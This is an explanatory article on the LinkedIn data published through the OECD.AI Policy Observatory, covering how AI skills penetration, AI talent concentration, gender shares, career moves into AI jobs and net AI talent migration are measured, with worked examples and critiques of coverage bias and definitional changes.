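# LinkedIn Data on AI Skills, Hiring and Migration in the OECD.AI Policy Observatory

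## How LinkedIn data reach the OECD and who is counted

Since 2020 the professional networking site LinkedIn has supplied the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with statistics on AI skills, hiring and migration. The figures come from the profiles that LinkedIn members write about themselves. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries that compiles comparable statistics and advises governments on policy. It publishes the LinkedIn figures by country on its online AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, and uses them in its reports.

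OECD.AI builds on the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The site has a database of AI policies from around the world and a section of charts called "Trends & data", where governments can compare themselves with one another. Much of the material in those charts belongs to outside partners. LinkedIn's comes from its Economic Graph, the combined data it holds on members, companies, jobs, skills and schools. LinkedIn (2025) reported that the graph covered 1 billion members, 69 million companies, 14 million jobs and 41,000 skills.

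### What official statistics miss

Governments count workers mainly through labour force surveys, which ask a sample of households about their jobs and sort the answers into occupations. The international classification behind most of these surveys dates from 2008 and has no separate category for people who build AI systems. A machine learning engineer may be counted among software developers, statisticians or other engineers, along with many people who do not work with AI. The OECD estimates in *Skills in the AI Age* (2026) that about 1% of the workforce has AI skills, so an ordinary household survey in a small country will reach only a few of these workers.

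One way around the problem is to use job advertisements. The OECD working paper *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* defines the AI workforce as people with the skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning to build and maintain AI systems. It uses online job advertisements to measure how strongly employers in each occupation demand AI skills, then applies that intensity to the number of people in the occupation, taken from labour force surveys. If 5% of advertisements for software developers asked for AI skills and a country had 200,000 developers, a simple version of the calculation would give 10,000 AI workers. The method's weakness is its assumption that people already in a job resemble the people employers are advertising for. LinkedIn data do not need that assumption, because workers describe themselves in their profiles, but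 they have other weaknesses.

### From the 2020 note to the current data

The methodological note *OECD.AI data from partners* (2020), last updated in June of that year, lists LinkedIn as one of three data partners, alongside Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific publications, and Event Registry, which tracks online news. The AI laboratory of Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute built the charts. In the note, the OECD acknowledged that methods for measuring AI were still evolving and that definitional problems could affect the results, but argued that timely trends from partners with transparent methods could still be useful to policy makers.

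LinkedIn's first contribution covered the spread of AI skills within countries and their movement between countries. The migration figures came from an older arrangement between LinkedIn and the World Bank. *World Bank Group-LinkedIn Data Insights* (Zhu, Fritzler and Orlowski, 2018) describes this arrangement as a three-year effort to find out how far LinkedIn's data could inform policy. Its first phase covered 100 countries with at least 100,000 LinkedIn members each.

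In February 2021, the OECD launched a larger set of indicators at a public session, *Using live data on AI jobs and skills*. The indicators covered demand for AI jobs and skills by country, skills penetration and migration, women in AI research and development, and software skills. LinkedIn's chief data officer, Igor Perisic, spoke at the session, as did people from the Jožef Stefan Institute, GitHub and Elsevier. By October 2024, when the OECD announced the next major release in *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*, the indicators also covered hiring, the concentration of AI talent and career changes into AI jobs.

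The site has since added data for years after 2023. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, list the series they downloaded for a study of AI and employment. The hiring index ran monthly from January 2018 to January 2026, the migration figures reached 2025, and the skills penetration figures reached 2024. The OECD's methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, still gives 2015–2023 as the period over which LinkedIn counts skills, so a user of the newer figures cannot tell from it whether the method has changed.

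Users would look for the terms of the partnership in *OECD.AI data from partners* and *LinkedIn data*, but neither gives a duration, a price, or any right for the OECD to audit the underlying records. Neither contains a commitment from LinkedIn to keep a series going. The closest thing to a commitment is a 2020 footnote stating that the two organisations "plan to work closely" to update the information as the methodology evolves.

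### What LinkedIn shares and what it keeps

OECD.AI shows aggregate shares, rates and ratios for a country, an industry or a gender, while individual profiles stay with LinkedIn. Economists and data scientists at LinkedIn's Economic Graph Research Institute decide which aggregates are fit to release. According to *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*, they set minimum levels for the number of members in a country, the number reporting certain skills, and the share whose gender LinkedIn can infer. According to the 2020 note, a migration result appeared only if at least 50 members in the skill group had moved in every year, a rule meant to protect members' privacy.

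LinkedIn also withholds the counts behind some of its ratios. Bertamini and colleagues point out that, for the hiring index, it publishes neither the number of AI specialists hired nor the total number of hires, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two changed when the index rises. They found no public version history, although two downloads of the same index gave them different numbers. Outside researchers therefore cannot recalculate the figures from the underlying counts and have to accept LinkedIn's classification of skills and jobs as given.

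### Which countries and workers the data cover

A country enters the sample if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its labour force and records at least 10 AI hires in any given month. The exception is India, where LinkedIn covers less than 40% of the labour force. The OECD includes it because of its growing weight in the world economy, but *LinkedIn data* warns that the picture may be less complete than for other countries.

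The rule limits which countries are covered. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) receives similar data from LinkedIn for its annual *AI Index*, which describes a sample of 48 countries and territories. Most are in Europe or the Americas, and the sample doesn't include China or Japan.

Within a country that passes the test, up to 60% of the labour force may still be missing, and there is no reason to think that the missing workers resemble the rest. People join LinkedIn because a public profile helps them find work, customers or staff, which matters more to a software engineer than to a bus driver. The OECD warns users not to assume that such data represent the whole labour market and considers them most informative in "tech-enabled industries". LinkedIn similarly limited the site where it published its World Bank data to industries where its data were "comprehensive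 enough to provide an emerging picture", according to a passage reproduced in The Living Library's *Digital Data for Development*. On migration, the OECD found the best coverage among skilled workers moving between high-income countries.

This bias partly helps when counting AI specialists, because LinkedIn covers their kind of workforce well. But it distorts their share of all members. In a hypothetical country, 4 million of the 10 million workers use LinkedIn, including all 40,000 AI specialists. AI specialists then make up 1% of LinkedIn members but only 0.4% of the labour force. If another 4 million nurses, drivers and shop workers open accounts, the LinkedIn share drops to 0.5% even though the number of specialists has not changed. The OECD therefore advises caution with its measure of AI talent concentration, which is AI talent as a share of a country's LinkedIn members.

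A second bias arises because members choose which skills to list, and nobody tests them. A job seeker has a reason to add "machine learning" after a short course, while an established researcher may not have edited a profile for years. How people describe their skills may well differ between countries and professions, and it can change quickly when a term becomes fashionable. A rise in listed AI skills can therefore mean that members have gained new skills or that they have relabelled skills they already had.

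### AI skills, AI jobs and AI talent

LinkedIn recognises more than 41,000 standardised skills of every kind. Its taxonomists sort them into 249 groups using a similarity index that compares the mix of skills across industries. *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI* wrongly presents all 41,000 as AI skills, and the methodological note is the better source on this point. In 2020, LinkedIn recognised 35,000 skills, also sorted into 249 groups.

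Since 2023 LinkedIn has divided AI skills into two groups. AI engineering skills are the technical skills needed to build AI systems, including machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, deep learning and the programming library TensorFlow. AI literacy skills are those needed to use finished tools, and include prompt engineering, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Midjourney. The 2020 list of leading AI skills was less specific to AI. It included "data structures" and Pandas, a general tool for handling data, which are not among the leading AI engineering skills the OECD now names.

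An AI job is an occupation that requires AI skills. LinkedIn first standardises its members' job titles into about 15,000 occupations, then merges those into about 3,600 broader ones that ignore seniority, so junior and senior data scientists belong to the same occupation. It then looks at how common AI skills are among the people in each. Machine learning engineers, computer vision engineers and data scientists qualify, but software engineers and data analysts do not. The job category therefore also depends, indirectly, on self-reported skills. If enough people in an occupation began to list AI engineering skills, LinkedIn could reclassify the occupation, and members who had not changed their profiles would then be counted as having AI jobs.

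AI talent is the term for the people whom most of the indicators count, and the OECD has defined it in more than one way. In *LinkedIn data* a member is AI talent if he or she works in an AI job. In *Skills in the AI Age*, the OECD counts anyone who has listed at least two AI engineering skills, or who holds or has ever held an AI job. Applied to some invented members, the two rules give different answers:

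| LinkedIn member | Works in an AI job | Two AI engineering skills, or an AI job now or in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist who lists no AI skills | Counted | Counted |
| Software engineer who lists machine learning and deep learning | Not counted | Counted |
| Former machine learning engineer who now runs a restaurant | Not counted | Counted |
| Marketing manager who lists ChatGPT and prompt engineering | Not counted | Not counted |

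The second rule always counts more people as AI talent. People are also unlikely to lose that status under it, because a past job counts permanently. The choice of rule matters most for software engineers, a large group, many of whom may list a couple of AI skills without specialising in AI.

The OECD's methodological note is inconsistent about who counts as AI talent. Its section on migration refers to members "with AI skills/holding AI jobs", and elsewhere it calls AI talent the more comprehensive measure because it "also encompasses" people with AI job titles. Both passages make sense only if skills alone can qualify someone. LinkedIn's own account of its method, which Stanford HAI prints in the appendix to its 2026 report, matches this broader rule. The broader rule is therefore the better guide to recent figures, and the note's one-line definition is probably an oversimplification. Both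 rules miss some people who know AI well. The OECD mentions policy makers and researchers who work extensively on AI but may not count as AI talent.

### The breaks in 2019 and 2023

Changes in definition caused two breaks in the migration series. Before 2019, LinkedIn counted the movements of members with AI skills on their profiles. From 2019 it also included members with AI job titles, and the OECD advises caution in comparing figures from before and after that year. From 2023, only AI engineering skills count towards the migration figures. Without that restriction, the spread of chatbots could have quickly led LinkedIn to count many office workers as AI talent.

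The OECD reports the share of women among people with AI engineering skills from 2016 onwards, so LinkedIn must have applied the 2023 categories to older records for at least that series. The methodological note does not state whether it did the same for other series, so a jump in any of them between 2022 and 2023 may reflect a real change in the labour market or just the new categories. LinkedIn also periodically refreshes its lists of skills, and the OECD warns users against comparing downloads made at different times because the concepts that count as AI may have changed in between.

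### The same data at Stanford

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes LinkedIn's 2025 figures on AI hiring, talent concentration and migration, the same measures that OECD.AI publishes. LinkedIn devised the methods for both, and it thanks OECD.AI for feedback on them in its notes for Stanford.

Agreement between the two publications therefore does not independently confirm their findings. The OECD lists Luxembourg among the countries that attracted more AI talent than they lost in 2024, and Stanford ranks it first for 2025, but both rely on LinkedIn's count of members who changed the location on their profiles. If LinkedIn's members in Luxembourg are unusual, both publications will be wrong in the same direction. Job advertisements offer a check from outside LinkedIn, but the OECD and Stanford have both relied on the same supplier for that data, the labour market data company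 Lightcast.

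## How common AI skills are in each country

OECD.AI publishes two LinkedIn measures of how common AI skills are in a country. AI skills penetration measures how prominent AI skills are among the skills that people in each occupation list on their profiles. AI talent concentration is the share of a country's LinkedIn members who are AI specialists. The two can rank countries very differently. For example, India ranks first in the world on penetration but outside the top ten on concentration.

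### The skill genome

To calculate penetration, LinkedIn counts how often members in each occupation list each skill. The most frequent skills often don't distinguish one occupation from another, because accountants, teachers and engineers all list Microsoft Word. LinkedIn therefore weights the counts with TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency"), a text-analysis technique for finding the words that set one document apart from others. It treats occupations as documents and skills as words.

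The weight of a skill is its frequency in the occupation multiplied by a number that shrinks as more occupations share the skill. For a skill *s* and an occupation *o*:

weight(*s*, *o*) = TF(*s*, *o*) × IDF(*s*)

IDF(*s*) = log(*N* / *n*) / log *N*

*N* is the number of occupations and *n* is the number in which the skill appears. The methodological note *LinkedIn data* describes IDF only in words, as a logarithmic measure that is close to 0 for very common skills and close to 1 for skills found in only a few occupations. Dividing by log *N* produces that range, though LinkedIn's exact formula may differ.

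Suppose Microsoft Word appears in 900 of 1,000 occupations and deep learning appears in 20. Their IDF values are about 0.015 and 0.57. If 30% of data scientists list Word and 12% list deep learning, the weights are about 0.005 and 0.068. Deep learning gets roughly 15 times the weight of Word, although fewer than half as many data scientists list it.

The 50 skills with the highest weights form the occupation's skill genome, and AI skills penetration is the share of those 50 that belong to LinkedIn's AI group. In the OECD's example, four of the 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, so penetration is 8%.

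The 8% is the share of engineers' top 50 skills that are AI skills, not the share of engineers who have AI skills. A small group of specialists can therefore have a large effect on it. The occupation scores 8% if a minority of engineers list machine learning, deep learning, TensorFlow and OpenCV and all four make the top 50, but only 2% if every engineer lists machine learning and no other AI skill. AI skills in the top 50 count equally whatever their rank, and those below it are not counted.

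The measure also changes slowly. For the 2023 release, LinkedIn counted the skills members had added since 2015, so a skill added eight years earlier had the same weight as a new one.

### Comparing a country with the world

A simple average across occupations would mostly show which countries have many technical occupations. LinkedIn instead compares each occupation with the same occupation elsewhere. It adds up a country's penetration rates across occupations and divides the total by the global average for the same set. With invented figures for three occupations:

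| Occupation | AI skills penetration in the country | Global average |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | 40% | 25% |
| Software engineer | 6% | 5% |
| Financial analyst | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 48 | 32 |

The country's relative AI skills penetration is 48/32, or 1.5, so AI skills are one and a half times as frequent there as the global average for these occupations.

Nearly all of the country's lead comes from machine learning engineers. Without them the ratio would be 8/7, or about 1.1. But the number of machine learning engineers doesn't affect the score, which would be 1.5 with 500 of them or with 50,000, provided the country met LinkedIn's minimum numbers for publication. A high score therefore shows that people in certain jobs list more AI skills than their counterparts abroad, but not how many such people the country has.

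The choice of occupations is also a problem. According to *LinkedIn data*, if Peru had only two occupations with AI skills, LinkedIn would calculate the global average from those two alone. Occupations with no AI skills in a country therefore drop out of the comparison instead of lowering its score. If the financial analysts in the invented country stopped listing AI skills, their row would disappear and the ratio would rise slightly to 46/30, or 1.53, even though the country had fewer AI skills. If LinkedIn kept the row and entered a zero, the ratio would fall to 1.44.

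The same score may be based on two occupations in one country and two hundred in another. The OECD's charts would be easier to interpret if they showed how many occupations each ratio covers.

The ratio is also a poor measure of a country's progress over time, because the global average changes too. If penetration in a country rose from 8% to 12% while the average for the same occupations rose from 5% to 10%, its ratio would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. The "global" average covers only the countries in LinkedIn's sample.

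India had the highest score in the world, 3.0, according to the Indian news site ThePrint's report on the 2026 *AI Index*. This means that in the occupations where India can be compared with other countries, AI skills take up three times the usual share of the skill genome. ThePrint left out the adjustment for occupation and explained the score as AI skills appearing in Indian members' profiles at three times the global average. The score could be high because Indian engineers do more AI work than engineers elsewhere, or because they list more of their skills when facing stiffer competition for jobs. LinkedIn's low coverage of India's workforce adds to the uncertainty.

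### AI talent as a share of members

AI talent concentration does count people. Stanford HAI published figures for 2025, which include the following:

| Country | AI talent as a share of LinkedIn members | Women as a share of AI talent |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2.10% | 26.4% |
| Singapore | 1.82% | 38.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1.60% | 29.9% |
| Ireland | 1.31% | 32.1% |
| Switzerland | 1.25% | 26.5% |
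| Finland | 1.23% | 37.5% |
| Germany | 1.15% | 25.1% |
| India | 1.01% | 30.6% |
| Canada | 1.01% | 32.7% |

About one in 48 of Israel's LinkedIn members is AI talent, twice the proportion in India. Israel's lead is large enough that modest differences in who uses LinkedIn would probably not overturn it. Countries further down the ranking are much closer together, with only 0.36 percentage points between Ireland in fourth place and Cyprus in fifteenth. Among them, many new members joining from outside the technology industry could move a country several places.

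The United States is not among the top 15 countries for AI talent concentration, although it is home to many of the leading AI companies. In 2025, AI talent made up about 1.1% of its male LinkedIn members and 0.6% of its female members. Concentration is the share of members who are AI talent, so a large country can have far more AI specialists than Israel or Luxembourg and still rank below them.

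These figures are shares of LinkedIn's members, and AI talent's share of the workforce is probably lower. News reports sometimes present the figures as shares of the workforce. The Jerusalem Post, for example, cited the 2024 figures as showing that AI talent made up 1.98% of Israel's workforce, 1.64% of Singapore's and 1.44% of Luxembourg's.

Between 2019 and 2025, concentration grew by 121% in the United Arab Emirates, 120% in India and 113% in Saudi Arabia. Stanford HAI also writes that it grew by at least 75% in every country in the sample. That is probably a mistake, since the chart covers only the 15 fastest-growing countries and 75% is the figure for Turkey, the lowest of them.

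In *Skills in the AI Age*, the OECD singled out India because its AI talent was growing faster than that of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, measured by the yearly change in LinkedIn members who declare AI skills. India started from a low base, since growth of 120% to reach 1.01% implies a concentration of about 0.46% in 2019. Some of the increase may come from members relabelling their skills. The figures are good evidence that more Indians present themselves as AI specialists, but weaker evidence that India's training programmes are working.

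### Women

The data that the OECD released in October 2024 included a breakdown by gender. According to *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*, women made up 26.8% of people with AI engineering skills in 2023, up from 24.9% in 2016. (The methodological note gives 26.7% for 2023.) At that pace, women's share would take about another 85 years to reach half. It rose in 33 of 43 countries between 2022 and 2023. Singapore had the highest share, at nearly 35%.

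Among the industries covered, education had the highest share of women, at 29%, up from 27% in 2016. The OECD suggests that this may be because more women work in education generally. The share rose by two to three percentage points in technology, manufacturing and professional services. In finance it fell from 31% to 28%, still slightly above the average for all industries. The share in finance could have fallen even if no women left, because financial firms may have hired women more slowly than men.

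Stanford HAI's 2025 figures range from 23.4% in Brazil to 42.0% in Romania, with the United States at 34.3%. Stanford HAI describes the gender balance as mostly flat since 2016, while the OECD emphasises slow growth. Both can be true, because a rise of two points in seven years is hard to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

When members have not stated their gender, LinkedIn infers it from the pronouns on their profiles or from their first names, and it leaves out anyone it cannot classify as a man or a woman. First names indicate gender more reliably in some languages than in others, so the errors and omissions probably vary by country. LinkedIn publishes figures by gender only for countries that meet certain minimums, including having more than 100,000 members. This may explain why South Korea and Indonesia appear in Stanford HAI's charts of AI hiring but not in its charts of gender.

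OECD.AI also publishes relative AI skills penetration for women. LinkedIn compares women in a country with women worldwide in the same occupations, so a high score doesn't mean that AI skills are more common among women than men in that country. Suppose AI skills make up 6% of women's skill genomes in a country and 3% of women's worldwide, while the figures for men are 12% and 8%. Women then score 2.0 and men 1.5, even though AI skills are twice as common in men's skill genomes there.

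In India, AI talent made up a little over 1% of both female and male LinkedIn members in 2025, but women were only 31% of the country's AI talent because men far outnumber women among LinkedIn's Indian members. Based on the published rates, women make up only about 30% of the Indian members whose gender LinkedIn could identify. A government that looked only at the rates could miss the gender gap in AI talent, much of which comes from who has a LinkedIn profile.

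The gender gap also appears outside LinkedIn's data. The OECD's *Skills in the AI Age* reports that women account for 25% of AI researchers and only 11% of sole-authored publications.

### Where people entering AI jobs come from

The October 2024 release also shows what occupations people held before they moved into AI jobs, based on five years of data from 19 countries. LinkedIn counts a move only if the member has never held the new occupation before. It leaves out graduates' first jobs and moves between employers within the same occupation.

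In Singapore, 56% of people who entered an AI occupation came from a non-AI one, and software engineers alone made up 17% of all entrants. The other 44% already worked in AI, including data scientists, who made up about a fifth of all entrants. Their moves from one AI occupation to another, such as from data scientist to machine learning engineer, did not add to the number of people in AI jobs.

The OECD concluded from these figures that countries need comprehensive programmes to retrain workers. The figures give some support to this, but LinkedIn defines a non-AI background broadly. It counts software engineers and research assistants as non-AI workers, and many of them may have used machine learning for years before their job title changed, so they may have needed little or no retraining. A study of retraining would need data on what skills people had before they moved and whether they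 had taken a course. Because LinkedIn excludes first jobs, the data also don't show how many AI workers come straight from university, which governments would need to know before choosing between retraining programmes and more university places.

LinkedIn withholds small groups, so the published percentages for moves between occupations are probably shares of only the groups large enough to publish. In Spain, software engineers made up 39% of those entering AI research, data scientists 37% and postdoctoral researchers 24%. These add up to exactly 100%, although some people probably entered from other occupations too.

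### An estimate from outside LinkedIn

The OECD also has an estimate that does not depend on who joins LinkedIn. Green and Lamby combined job advertisements with labour force surveys in their 2023 working paper, *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, and estimated that about 1% of the workforce has AI skills, a share that has almost tripled in less than a decade.

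Green and Lamby's percentage looks close to LinkedIn's figures for 2025, which are between 1% and 1.3% for countries such as Ireland, Germany and Canada, but the similarity is partly a coincidence. Their percentage is a share of all workers, while LinkedIn's better coverage of AI specialists should make its percentages higher than theirs for the same group.

In 2023, about 0.4% of LinkedIn's male members and 0.2% of its female members worldwide had AI skills, much lower than 1%. Some of the difference is because LinkedIn's membership extends well beyond the OECD. Definitions probably explain some of it too, since LinkedIn's AI engineering group is narrower than the set of skills Green and Lamby looked for. LinkedIn may not count a statistician who could build a model but lists no AI skills.

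LinkedIn classifies each member separately, while Green and Lamby assign a share of each occupation to the AI workforce without identifying which people belong to it. If women are a quarter of all software developers, a simple version of Green and Lamby's calculation would also make them a quarter of the developers counted as AI workers, even if female developers were less likely than male developers to work on AI. LinkedIn's data could show that difference, as long as women and men are equally likely to list the skills they have.

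Green and Lamby's approach is the better starting point for estimating the size of a country's AI workforce, because it uses labour force surveys, which are designed to represent all workers. LinkedIn's data are more useful for timely detail on particular groups, such as women in finance or software engineers moving into AI jobs.

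## Which countries gain and lose AI talent

OECD.AI also publishes figures on net AI talent migration, which is the number of AI specialists who move to a country minus the number who leave, per 10,000 LinkedIn members in that country. The OECD has used this measure to suggest that some countries may be suffering a "brain drain".

### From a changed location to a migration rate

LinkedIn records a move when a member changes the location on their profile. The OECD's note, *LinkedIn data*, gives the example of a change from Paris to London. The move counts as AI talent migration if the member has AI skills or holds an AI job at the time. The note sets no minimum stay, whereas official migration statistics often count only people who stay for about a year. Members don't have to change employer either, so an AI engineer who moves to Lisbon but keeps working remotely for a Paris company counts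 as soon as she updates her profile.

The method comes from a partnership between LinkedIn and the World Bank. Zhu and colleagues built and tested its measures of skills, industry employment and migration. LinkedIn supplied the data free of charge, and the World Bank says this was the first time the company had shared such a dataset worldwide with an outside organisation as a public good. Anyone can download the migration files by country, industry and skill, but the World Bank's latest update covers only 2019–2022. The OECD still credits the partnership for its migration data, but its series runs to 2025, so LinkedIn presumably supplies the later years directly.

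The rate for a country in a given year is:

net AI talent migration = (arrivals − departures) / LinkedIn members × 10,000

Suppose 1,000 AI specialists move from a large country to a small one and 400 move the other way. The small country gains a net 600 people. If it has 2 million LinkedIn members, its rate is +3.0 per 10,000 members. If the large country has 60 million members, its rate is −0.1, although it lost as many people as the small country gained. The rates of different countries therefore do not add up to zero, and small countries tend to appear at both ends of a ranking.

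Small countries' rates are also volatile. A company that transfers 60 engineers to a country with 300,000 members raises that country's rate by 2.0, while the same transfer to a country with 60 million members raises the rate by 0.01.

The denominator is all of a country's LinkedIn members, not just its AI specialists, so the rate does not show what share of those specialists the country has gained or lost. Two countries with 2 million members and a net gain of 600 both score +3.0. But if the first has 40,000 AI specialists and the second has 10,000, the gain adds 1.5% to the first country's AI workforce and 6% to the second's. The rate can also change when migration does not. If the second country's membership grew from 2 million to 2.4 million, the same net gain of 600 would give a rate of +2.5.

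### Gains and losses in 2024 and 2025

In *Skills in the AI Age*, the OECD reports that Luxembourg, Switzerland, Ireland and Germany attracted more AI talent than they lost in 2024, while Israel, India and Hungary had net outflows. Its chart also shows figures for 2019, but LinkedIn narrowed its definition of AI skills in 2023, so it is safer to compare countries within 2024 than to compare one country's 2019 and 2024 figures.

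The OECD's text names these countries without giving their rates. Press coverage of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which also uses LinkedIn data, gives some figures. India's rate was −1.55, according to *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention*. The United Arab Emirates had the third-highest rate in the world, at +4.1, and Saudi Arabia's was +1.61, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race*.

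For 2025, the website StrongYes ranks Luxembourg first and gives net gains per 10,000 LinkedIn members of +4.4 for the United Arab Emirates, +1.22 for the United States and +1.04 for the United Kingdom. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that more people moved, because some countries have far more members than others. A rate of +1.22 would mean a net gain of 24,400 specialists in a country with 200 million members, while +4.4 would mean 3,520 in a country with 8 million.

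India's loss looks small relative to its AI workforce. It has roughly 100 AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members, so an annual net loss of 1.55 per 10,000 is about 1.5% of its AI talent.

ThePrint reported a much larger net outflow for India, 16.9 in 2025, the largest of any country in the dataset. That number probably comes from Zeki, a talent analytics firm that tracks AI authors and inventors, and not from LinkedIn. The two figures describe different groups of people, so the tenfold difference between them does not show a one-year increase in India's losses.

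### Whether a net outflow means brain drain

The OECD suggests that a net outflow "might indicate an AI 'brain drain'", in which highly specialised workers leave for better jobs. The data do not record why people move, so a member who leaves Israel because of war, or to join a spouse, counts the same as one who leaves for a higher salary.

A net figure also doesn't show how many people move in each direction. A country that loses 100 specialists and attracts none has the same net loss as one that loses 10,000 and attracts 9,900, although the second exchanges far more workers with other countries. *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI*, a study by Liu and Khurana for the World Bank, uses LinkedIn data to compare outflows with inflows in 2022. Between two and three highly skilled digital workers left India for each one who arrived. In Bangladesh, Lebanon, Nigeria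 and Ukraine, the ratio was between three and four. If India's ratio for AI talent were 2.5, its net loss of 1.55 per 10,000 members would consist of about 2.6 departures and 1.0 arrivals.

Many people who leave a country later return to it. *Return Migration and Human Capital Flows* (Amanzadeh, Kermani and McQuade, 2024) reconstructed the careers of about 450 million people from online professional profiles. It found that about 10% of skilled migrants returned to their country of origin within a year, 33% within five years and 38% within ten. Another 12% had moved to a third country within ten years. At these rates, if 1,000 specialists left a country in one year, about 330 would be back five years later, but the figure for the year they left would count all 1,000 as losses.

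Returning migrants may also bring back valuable experience. For workers from emerging economies, Amanzadeh and colleagues estimated that an extra year of experience in the United States raised pay by 59–204% more than an extra year at home. But migrants who returned from the United States were less able than those who stayed, as measured by earnings after accounting for experience, education and employer. Compared with people who had never left home, returnees were 6.3% more able and those who stayed were 16.5% more able. A country could therefore get back as many people as it lost and still be worse off.

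India's return rate is relatively low, and its skilled workers emigrate at twice the global rate. These figures and the ratio of departures to arrivals make brain drain more plausible than India's net rate alone would.

But India has been adding AI specialists much faster than it has been losing them. Its AI talent concentration grew from about 46 to 101 per 10,000 members between 2019 and 2025. That is an average increase of about nine a year, roughly six times the net loss in 2024. Some of the growth may come from members relabelling existing skills, and new graduates do not replace experienced researchers, but India's pool of AI talent almost certainly grew despite emigration. Israel also had a net outflow in 2024, but it had the highest concentration of AI talent in the world in 2025.

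Conversely, LinkedIn can miss the departure of students who leave before they become AI specialists. For example, an Indian graduate with no AI skills on her profile might move to the United States for a master's degree and then become a machine learning engineer there. If LinkedIn classifies her by her profile at the time of the move, as the OECD's note implies, the data would show no loss of AI talent for India when she left, but a gain if she later returned. Amanzadeh and colleagues found that about 23% of skilled migrants left their home country for education, and that the share was around half in China, Colombia and Iran. The measure could therefore understate the long-term loss of talent from countries that send many students abroad.

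Late profile updates mostly affect when a move is counted. Someone who moves in November but updates their location in February may be counted in the wrong year, and someone who never updates it is not counted. Job seekers may also list the city where they hope to work before they have moved. These errors matter less over several years, so a net outflow every year is stronger evidence of brain drain than a net outflow in a single year.

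India's low coverage on LinkedIn also makes its figure harder to interpret. Amanzadeh and colleagues argue that people who move abroad are more likely than others to keep a professional profile, especially if they move to a country where most professionals have one. For example, a country might have 10 million skilled workers, 4 million of them on LinkedIn, and a net loss of 1,000 AI specialists, all LinkedIn members. LinkedIn's rate would be −2.5 per 10,000 members, but the loss would be only 1.0 per 10,000 skilled workers.

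Amanzadeh and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to people who have lived in a country with high coverage. Someone who has lived only in a country with 20% coverage gets a weight of five, while someone who has also worked in a country with full coverage gets a weight of one. The OECD's note doesn't describe a correction like this. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because an emigrant who joins LinkedIn only after arriving abroad has no earlier location to change.

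The net rate is therefore a reason to look for brain drain, but not enough to establish it. Liu and Khurana similarly call their own LinkedIn figures a "partial view" of migration and recommend combining them with other sources, preferably administrative records and representative datasets.

### How much migration LinkedIn captures

The most direct test of LinkedIn's migration data is to compare it with official figures. According to a footnote in *OECD.AI data from partners*, LinkedIn captured roughly 21.4% of the migration flows in the OECD's own dataset for 2015, with the best coverage for skilled workers moving between rich countries. The OECD's current methodological note omits this figure.

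LinkedIn's coverage of AI specialists is probably much higher than 21.4%, because the OECD's dataset includes many migrants who have little reason to use LinkedIn, such as children, refugees and farm workers. But the comparison is more than a decade old and did not measure AI specialists separately.

High coverage would not guarantee an accurate net rate either, because a net rate is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose 1,000 specialists enter a country and 1,000 leave. If LinkedIn records 60% of the arrivals but only 50% of the departures, it will report a net gain of 100 when the true figure is zero. This difference in coverage could easily arise if immigrants update their profiles to find work while emigrants who have already arranged a job do not.

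Later tests have been more encouraging. Amanzadeh and colleagues compared their profile data with a US government household survey for 2018–2022 and found that the number of college-educated people arriving from each country matched closely. Their figures also closely matched statistics on foreign students in the United States and an international database of college-educated migrants. These checks support using profiles to study skilled migration in general, but they provide weaker support for OECD.AI's rates, because Amanzadeh and colleagues weighted their data for coverage and used job histories instead of the location on the profile.

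Researchers have also used LinkedIn's audience estimates for advertisers. In *Global Gender Gaps in the International Migration of Professionals on LinkedIn*, Jacobs, Theile and colleagues (2024) define a migrant as someone whose country of employment has changed. They warn that LinkedIn's users are younger and more male than the general population.

*Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2026) used the same kind of data to map where graduates of 1,504 universities live. The patterns were consistent with the World Bank's analysis, but that analysis also used LinkedIn data, so the agreement provides little evidence about people who are not on the site. Prama and colleagues call for comparisons with administrative and survey data.

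### Interface's study of Europe

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank interface, provides a more specific comparison for AI talent. It compares April 2024 with September 2025, using profiles collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Interface identified about 1.6 million AI workers among the 616 million people in the September 2025 data. It used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to sort these workers into three levels, from people with some knowledge of AI to the researchers and engineers who build deep learning systems.

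Germany ranked fifth in the world for the number of AI workers. It had more than 17,000 at the most specialised level, making it one of Europe's main centres for them. This fits the OECD's report that Germany gained AI talent in 2024, but the number of specialists in a country does not show how many moved there.

Interface also used the country where people took their first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. The share of AI workers trained at home rose in several countries:

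| Country | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 46.0% | 49.8% |
| Switzerland | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| Finland | 50.2% | 59.1% |
| Norway | 44.6% | 47.9% |

The share of AI workers trained at home can rise whether a country gains or loses workers through migration. If Germany's AI workforce had grown from 100,000 to 110,000, for example, the number trained abroad would have risen from 54,000 to about 55,200, and most of the growth would have come from people trained in Germany. If the workforce had stayed at 100,000, the number trained abroad would have fallen to about 50,200.

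Interface found that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, for the first time in the period it studied. Its 2024 study, *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from*, had found that European countries were losing significant AI talent to the United States. The reversal is consistent with LinkedIn's positive rate for the United States in 2025, because that rate combines flows with every country. The United States could lose specialists to Europe and still gain overall because of arrivals from India and elsewhere.

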